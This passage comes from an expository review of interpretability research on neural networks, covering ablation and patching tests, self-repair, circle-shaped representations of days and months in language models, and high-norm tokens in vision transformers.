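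One would expect effects this small if several units contribute to the same task. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, therefore removed units in groups from a similar network with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy at recognising ski resorts in the training pictures, then tested on new pictures. Removing the top four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

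The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. A snow detector is useful for many kinds of scene, so it can have a clear role despite low class selectivity. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a recognisable concept were the ones important to several classes. Their results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, because selectivity for a single class is a poor guide to what a unit contributes.

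### Groups of neurons in language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They collected pairs of problems for 46 tasks, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, in which a small change alters the right answer. For each neuron they estimated the effect of swapping its activation between the two versions as

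effect ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*m*/∂*a*

where *a* and *a*′ are its activations in the two versions and *m* is the model's preference for one answer over the other. They then actually swapped the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and measured the loss of accuracy on every other task.

| Neurons important for | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
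| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Averaged over all pairs of tasks, the loss was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results. The comparison with other domains controls for the number of neurons changed, but not necessarily for the size of the change, since the activations of neurons important for arithmetic may hardly differ between two versions of a social problem. Some overlap within a domain is also expected because some of the tasks are closely related, such as arithmetic in different formats.

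Han and colleagues suggest that this division, which resembles the one in the human brain, may be a general principle of intelligent systems. Their experiments show that these six models use partly separate neurons. But all six are transformers trained on human text, so the division could come from their architecture or training text rather than from the demands of the tasks.

### Clusters compared with random groups

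Han and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on behaviour, whereas Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, grouped them by their weights and then asked whether the groups had distinct roles. Filan treated each neuron as a point in a graph and the absolute weight between two neurons as the strength of their link. A clustering algorithm then divided the graph so that links were strong within clusters and weak between them. All six large image-recognition networks tested divided more cleanly than copies with shuffled weights.

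A clean division into clusters does not show that the clusters do different jobs. Suppose a unit passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling every weight into the unit and halving every weight out of it leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the graph, so it can change the clusters.

Filan therefore ran further tests, versions of which first appeared in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). These compared the part of each cluster in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer. A cluster is important if removing it lowers accuracy more than removing the random groups does. It is coherent if its neurons handle related things. One measure of coherence was how unevenly removing the cluster affected different classes, and another was how strongly a single artificial image could activate all its neurons.

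Let *p*ᵢ be cluster *i*'s rank among the random groups, as a fraction, with low values for the most important or coherent. The rank score is

−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

which averages 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random groups. A few exceptional clusters can raise this score even if the rest are ordinary. Filan therefore also averaged 2*x*/(*x* + μ), where *x* is the damage from removing a cluster and μ is the average damage from removing its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference. The table gives the range over four ways of clustering, which used either weights or correlated activity, and either the whole network or one layer at a time.

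| Network | Importance, rank score | Importance, average size | Coherence by class, rank score | Coherence by picture, rank score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.46–2.13 | 0.88–1.12 | 0.91–1.03 | 1.21–1.36 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.10–1.73 | 0.81–1.08 | 0.70–0.94 | 1.02–1.10 |
| VGG, small pictures | 1.15–1.56 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.97–2.12 | 1.00–2.67 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.66–2.54 | 1.06–1.21 | 0.49–0.70 | 1.72–1.90 |

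The clusters only partly passed. The rank score for importance was above 0.98 in all 16 cases, but removing a cluster did more damage on average than removing a random group in only seven. Four of those seven were in VGG-16, where the largest value, 1.21, corresponds to about 50% more damage. In most of the other cases, only a few clusters were unusually important. There was almost no sign that clusters specialised in particular classes.

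The result for artificial pictures is better, though it follows partly from the method. Neurons that tend to be active together are easier to activate with one picture, so clusters based on correlated activity should do well. In the VGG network for small pictures, these clusters scored 2.34 and 2.67, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for clusters based on weights. The evidence from VGG-16 is stronger because the clusters that scored 1.72 and 1.90 there were based only on weights. The random groups matched the clusters in layer and number of neurons but not in the size of their weights, which could account for some of the difference in importance.

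### Damage that spreads

Removing a part can also disrupt other parts that receive signals from it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues temporarily silenced the songbird brain area Nif, and the birds' learned songs deteriorated severely. Yet birds with permanent damage to Nif recovered their songs without treatment. Similarly, silencing motor cortex in rats disrupted learned movements that return after permanent damage to that area.

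In the songbirds, Otchy and colleagues traced the problem to HVC, an area that receives signals from Nif and helps control song. Silencing Nif disturbed HVC immediately. After a permanent lesion, the disturbance disappeared within days as the song recovered, apparently because HVC adjusted its own activity. A researcher who only silenced Nif briefly would have concluded that it was essential for song.

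An animal that recovers after losing part of a circuit can manage without that part, but may have used it before. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes birds whose song broke down for 30 to 90 days after researchers permanently muted many inhibitory cells in HVC. The song returned, although some activity in HVC remained abnormal.

An artificial network's weights do not adjust on their own after an ablation, but a little further training can restore much of the network's performance, as it did when Shi and colleagues masked the first token in Qwen3-4B.

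### Parts that compensate

Compensation can make an important part look unimportant. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques, gives an example from primates, in which the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanent damage to either area causes only a temporary problem with these movements, while damage to both causes a lasting one.

Language models can compensate for a removed component while processing the same input. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and colleagues that some later components, normally inactive, become active when a researcher removes an earlier one. Researchers call this self-repair. It also seems to occur in GPT-2 Small when the model completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to". Wang and colleagues found "name mover" heads that copy the right name, Mary,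 and backup heads that act similarly.

Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the score for "Mary" and a backup head adds nothing. If removing the name mover makes the backup head add 2, the score falls by only 1. A researcher can measure the name mover's own contribution by holding all later components at their original activations during the ablation. The score then falls by 3. This compensation by the backup head differs from the redundancy in Schiffman's networks, where the surplus rotations were active all along.

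### An edit that opens a new pathway

Patching can also succeed through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number *x*. It has three hidden units with activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The third unit carries the signal. The first also contains *x*, but the output doesn't depend on that unit. The second would affect the output but is always 0.

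We now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second. Their difference along this direction is (2, 2, 0), so the patched activations are (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had changed the signal. But the third unit still holds 1. The patch turned on the second unit, which is never active on real inputs, because the first unit differed between the runs.

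Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used an optimisation method to find a direction that seemed to encode which of the two names came first, in both a feed-forward block and the residual stream. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

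| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself. A direction found after replacing the block's weights with random numbers had an even stronger effect. The paper argues that the same problem explains why editing a fact can work in layers where the model does not store it.

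*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the test also rejects correct explanations. In the toy network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with only that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the unit that carries the signal.

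This objection depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues rescaled the remaining part to length one, and Wu and colleagues expected this to strengthen their case. But with rescaling, the patched activations are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, so the rescaled test rejects neither direction. This toy network is a poor place to judge the test because it has only one output, which depends on only one direction.

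Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so a single component matters if it removes nearly half of the preference. Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion" because the patch reveals a real fact about what the network can do.

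The route may not matter to someone who only wants to control the model, but it does matter for a claim about what the network normally uses. The best evidence on that question is the last row of the table, where replacing all the activations in the feed-forward block with ones from a real sentence slightly increased the preference for the right name. The block therefore does not seem to carry the signal in ordinary use, however one interprets the disputed test.

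### Several explanations that all pass

Even a perfect result may fit many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to check every circuit, meaning every subset of its units and connections. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the units of each could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways.

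Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from an algorithm to the network. XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these formulas have different intermediate steps. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to the network's activations so that intervening on the algorithm always had the same effect as intervening on the network. Both algorithms had such matches.

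The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number of explanations, so large models trained on many tasks may be less ambiguous than we would expect from their size. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that does nothing. Even so, none of the networks had a unique circuit reading.

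Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a network can appear to match an algorithm because of how researchers match the two. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers choose a map between its activations and the algorithm's variables. They then swap the value of one variable between two inputs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Most studies allow only linear maps, but the definition of implementing an algorithm does not require this.

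Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm, some map matches the two. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. The activations therefore identify the input, so a sufficiently flexible map can contain the whole algorithm. It can convert the activations into the algorithm's variables, and convert changed variables back into activations that give the required output. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on the task with two names in language models with random weights, even though these models cannot do the task.

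Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this, but some networks may encode information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be. They found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, which suggests that an explanation is more convincing if it fits the trained network with a much simpler map than an untrained one needs.

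### A predicted and specific change

An ablation is most informative when the researcher states beforehand which behaviour should change, how, and what should stay the same. Bau and colleagues came close to this with a network that generates pictures of churches. They identified 20 units that were active where trees appeared. Removing those units eliminated more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact, and parts of buildings that the trees had hidden became visible. Switching on 20 door units added a door where one made sense, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky or on a tree. These door units therefore affect doors specifically, and the network combines their signal with information about the surroundings.

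The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's residual stream passed a different kind of test. They found it using only the model's answers, but it matched predictions from earlier work on the circuit about which heads should write to it and which should read from it. It had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Patching along the direction they found changed the answer 74.8% of the time.

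Predictions can also distinguish between explanations that pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit by itself, which shows that the circuit is enough to compute XOR but not that the full network relies on it. An explanation that leaves out a unit implies the prediction that resampling that unit in the full network will not change the output. If the output does change, the explanation is at best incomplete, even if its circuit computes XOR.

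## Applying the tests together: two worked cases

An intervention can show whether a trained network uses a structure, but not why the structure exists. Finding out both where a structure came from and whether the network uses it takes several tests. It makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work, since its result may make the more demanding ones unnecessary.

### An ordered procedure

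1. Compare the network with a null model, such as the same architecture with random weights. If the regularity is just as strong there, the set-up can explain its presence, whether or not the finished network uses it. If it is much weaker, training produced it, but the cause could still be the optimizer rather than the task.

2. Repeat the training from different seeds. If some equally good runs lack the regularity, the task does not require it, and the random start probably explains why the other runs have it. If every run has it, the task may be the reason, but so may anything else the runs share.

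3. Change the regularity in the finished network, having said beforehand which behaviour should change and how. Make a control change of the same size too. If the predicted behaviour changes and the control has no such effect, the network uses the regularity. If nothing changes, the network probably doesn't use it, unless other parts duplicate it or compensate.

4. Follow the regularity through training. If it mattered early and is idle now, it is vestigial: the task explains its presence, but the finished network does not use it. If it was there before training began, it came from the set-up.

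5. Retrain with the suspected cause changed. If a new architecture or optimizer removes the regularity and performance holds up, the set-up explains it and the task does not require it. If it survives such changes but disappears when the training data change, the task is the better explanation.

This order depends on developers having released several seeds and intermediate versions of the model. If they haven't, obtaining repeated runs and training histories takes as much compute as retraining.

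### Five principles for explaining mechanisms

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, proposed five principles for explaining how a network produces a behaviour. They ask researchers to:

- treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, a direction or a circuit, as a hypothesis;
- distinguish information that a network contains from information it uses;
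- distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does;
- work out how the parts depend on one another;
- look for what stays the same across seeds, tasks and model sizes, and reconsider the choice of unit in that light.

All five principles rest on a "Principle 0", that every conclusion depends partly on the method of measurement. Researchers can apply the principles in any order and return to them as evidence comes in.

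The principles add two questions to the procedure above: whether the regularity is the right unit to test, and how several parts work together. Hu and colleagues illustrate the second question with mice that had to remember a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant motor area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern, but it did not when they silenced it in both halves. Each half could therefore keep the plan and restore it in the other, which an experiment on one half alone would not have revealed.

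The principles include repeated runs as a way to find the right level of description, but no step for finding out where a structure came from. A regularity that every run inherits from the same architecture would therefore pass. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B could satisfy all five principles, yet it took retraining to show that language modelling does not require these activations.

### The circle of days and months

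Language models place the days of the week and the months of the year in order, each around a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found these circles with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder that may use only a few latents at a time tends to cover a circle with many similar directions rather than two. They therefore grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the principal components. This revealed circles for weekdays and months in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

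To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, although it has the circles.

For the intervention, they number the days α = 0 to 6 and fit a linear map from the first five principal components to the point

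(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

They then moved the day's activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Llama and Mistral, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

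This is good evidence that the models read the day from the circle's plane, but weaker evidence that they calculate with the circle. Seven distinguishable points would be enough for later layers to identify the day in the question, and those layers could then find the answer another way.

### Adding without turning the circle

A model could add two days by rotating the circle two-sevenths of a turn. If it did, the answer should appear on the circle as soon as the model combines the day with the number. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. The model combines the two in the feed-forward block of layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

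The model does ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues located the part of the activation that carries the result and copied it from questions about months into plain addition problems. The model then gave the predicted number over 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and never named a month. The copied activations also distinguished 3 from 15, which would be the same point on a circle of twelve months because both mean March. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, made the model answer February.

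Only 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of this computation. Silencing them lowered accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons in the block lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons do use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than weeks or years.

These results are compatible with the earlier intervention, because moving August to another place on the circle would change the number that later layers add, and therefore the answer. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. Other models might rotate the circle, and Llama might too when it has to work out how far apart two months are.

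### The gaps between the days

The circle might also represent time within a day. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early" on a given day moved Mistral's representation slightly towards the day before, and "very late" moved it towards the day after. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the seven days in layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving along the curve shifted the model's probability from each day to the next in calendar order, whereas moving in a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours.

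In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the smooth change depended on intervening so close to the output. When they moved along such a curve at layer 2, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

They also tested the idea about time directly. If the gap between Wednesday and Thursday represents the hours of Wednesday, moving the model's representation of Wednesday into that gap should change how the model completes "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway to Thursday changed the predicted hour by about a minute. A move of the same size outside the circle's plane, along a direction that separates late from early, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" moved the days around the circle about as far as times of day did, so the small shifts that Engels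 and colleagues saw need not represent time.

The gaps also don't represent doubt about which day it is. As sentences made it less clear which of two days was meant, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle, not around it from one day to the other. In text from the web, the days also formed seven separate clusters once Gupta and colleagues had subtracted the effect each context had on all seven days. The model seems to use seven separate points that happen to lie on a circle.

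### Where the circle comes from

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle from a simple property of text. How often two months occur near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They began with word embeddings, simple models that give each word one vector and learn only from which words occur together. Such a model in effect learns the largest components of the matrix

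*M*ᵢⱼ ≈ log(*P*ᵢⱼ/(*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ))

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* close together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate probabilities.

Suppose that for months *n* and *j* the entry is *C*(*n* − *j*), which depends only on their distance around the year. Multiplying the matrix by a wave with *k* cycles per year gives

Σⱼ *C*(*n* − *j*) cos(2π*kj*/12) = λₖ cos(2π*kn*/12), where λₖ = Σₘ *C*(*m*) cos(2π*km*/12)

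The matrix only rescales the wave, so the wave is one of the matrix's components, and the matching sine wave has the same strength λₖ. The constant wave, *k* = 0, shifts all the months equally, so we can ignore it. Because *C* falls off smoothly with distance, the strongest remaining wave is the slowest, *k* = 1. The two main coordinates of month *n* are therefore proportional to cos(2π*n*/12) and sin(2π*n*/12), which place the month on a circle.

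The prediction closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model. The circle remained even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the matrix. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons and carry enough information to put the months in order, but number words, which have no season, could not do this.

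*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that the months form a circle in the principal components of the text data itself, and also in small autoencoders trained on that data. Weight decay kept related words grouped across a wider range of autoencoder sizes, so the optimizer may influence how clearly such structure appears.

### Classifying the circle

Feucht and colleagues call shapes of this kind "an artifact of data statistics", meaning that they come from the statistics of the text and not from the set-up. Those statistics are part of a language model's task, because it predicts text better if it represents December as closer to January than to July. The null model supports this reading, because the text has the pattern before any network learns from it. So does the comparison across models, because word embeddings, which are not transformers, also have the circle.

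A model can also use a structure that originates in the data. Llama and Mistral use a day's place on the circle to identify the day, so for them the circle belongs with the structures that the task explains and the network uses. Nobody has shown that they add by rotating the circle, and the evidence from Llama is against this. The evidence is also against a continuous clock. In GPT-2, which cannot do the sums, the circle may have a different use or none. It may help predict seasonal words, in which case moving "December" to July's place should make "beach" more likely and "ski" less likely.

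The missing test is retraining with different text. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (*Convergent Evolution*, 2026) ran this test on numbers. Patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 in every model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text. A linear probe could read a number's last digit from a transformer's vectors with about 87% accuracy, but did no better than guessing on an LSTM, an older design. It also failed on a transformer trained on text whose numbers had been replaced with random ones. A pattern can therefore remain after changes that destroy the information it seems to carry. Fu and colleagues suggest extending this work to weekdays and months.

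Researchers could randomly replace the month names in ordinary training text but leave worked calendar sums intact. If the model then learned the sums equally well without forming a circle, the circle would not be necessary for them. If a circle did form, the statistics of ordinary text could not be its only cause, and calendar arithmetic would become a likelier explanation.

### Bright spots in empty backgrounds

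A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and turns each one into a token. It usually also has a class token, which gathers information about the whole picture. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that maps of the class token's attention often had bright spots in featureless parts of the background. In the largest version of Meta's DINOv2 model, the tokens at these spots made up about 2% of all patch tokens and had a norm, or length, roughly ten times that of the others.

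These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training was complete. Among six sizes of DINOv2, the three largest had them. They fell on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain sky or wall.

Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to find out what the tokens contained. A probe identified a patch's position in the picture 42% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 23% of the time from a high-norm one. High-norm tokens held more information about the picture as a whole. A probe identified the type of aircraft in a picture 79% of the time from a single high-norm token, compared with 17% from a single ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models recognise patches that add little information and reuse those patches' tokens to store and process information about the whole picture.

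To test this, they retrained three kinds of model with registers, which are extra learned tokens that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared in all three. The table shows how registers affected image classification with a linear probe and a method that locates objects without labels.

| Model | Classification without registers | With registers | Locating objects without registers | With registers |
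|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7% | 84.7% | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2% | 78.1% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| DINOv2 | 84.3% | 84.8% | 35.3% | 55.4% |

Classification hardly changed, so none of these models needed high-norm patches to classify well. Object localization improved greatly in two of the three, as expected if they had been overwriting some of their patches.

### Removing them without full retraining

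Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, and later researchers found remedies that need less. In *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) add registers to a copy of an existing model. They run the frozen original on altered versions of each picture to get features without the bright spots, then train a small part of the copy's weights to reproduce those features.

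Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, used a method that requires no training. In one version of OpenCLIP, they traced the high-norm patches to about ten neurons, which they call register neurons. They silenced these neurons everywhere except at one chosen token, where they set each neuron to its highest activation in the image. The high norm moved to that token. Doing the same with random neurons did not move it, even with equally high activations.

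When the chosen token was an extra one outside the image, the bright spots disappeared and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification test, stayed at 71.3%. In DINOv2, the same change raised the score for locating objects from 32% to 54%, close to the 56% of a model trained with registers. Moving the large norm onto a patch can also erase the patch's content. Text pasted over an object misled OpenAI's CLIP model in 50.5% of cases, but only 7.5% after Jiang and colleagues moved the large norms onto the text.

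Silencing the register neurons without providing another token lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. Jiang and colleagues then kept the neurons silent but gave every attention head an extra key and value, which were averages over 1,000 images and so were the same for every input. Accuracy returned to 71.3%.

This result counts against storage as the main function, at least for classification in OpenCLIP. A constant fully replaced the high-norm tokens, even though it contains nothing about the particular picture. The probes had shown that such tokens contain information about the whole picture, but not that the model needs to read it from there. Likewise, fixing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B at their averages did no harm.

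### Classifying the patches

High-norm patches are best classed as structures that the set-up explains and the network uses. The drop in accuracy shows that OpenCLIP depends on them, and the recovery with a constant shows that the damage came from losing that constant, not from silencing the neurons. Retraining with registers shows that the patches themselves are unnecessary. The standard architecture has no separate place for whatever function they serve, so models repurpose tokens that carry little other information.

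The training history fits this account, since high-norm patches that appear only after a third of the training cannot be left over from the random initial weights. The comparison between models is less clear, because the original DINO lacks these patches but differs from DINOv2 in several ways. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which features of training produce the patches. Training one design from several seeds would help, particularly at a model size where the patches only just begin to appear.

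As with attention sinks, removing the patches may have moved their function elsewhere. A model with registers still has tokens that can supply a constant or hold shared information. The retraining experiment therefore shows that patches do not have to perform this function, but not that a vision transformer can work without it.

The most useful missing test would repeat the experiment with the constant in DINOv2, on both classification and tasks that need detail. If the constant again restored full performance, the idea of stored information would lose most of its support. If performance recovered only when the extra token held information from the same picture, DINOv2 would be using the token as a memory. The classification by origin could also change. If a model trained with gated attention, which can switch heads off directly, still developed high-norm patches carrying information it needs,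 the lack of an off switch could not explain them. A better explanation would be that the task requires somewhere to store information about the whole picture.
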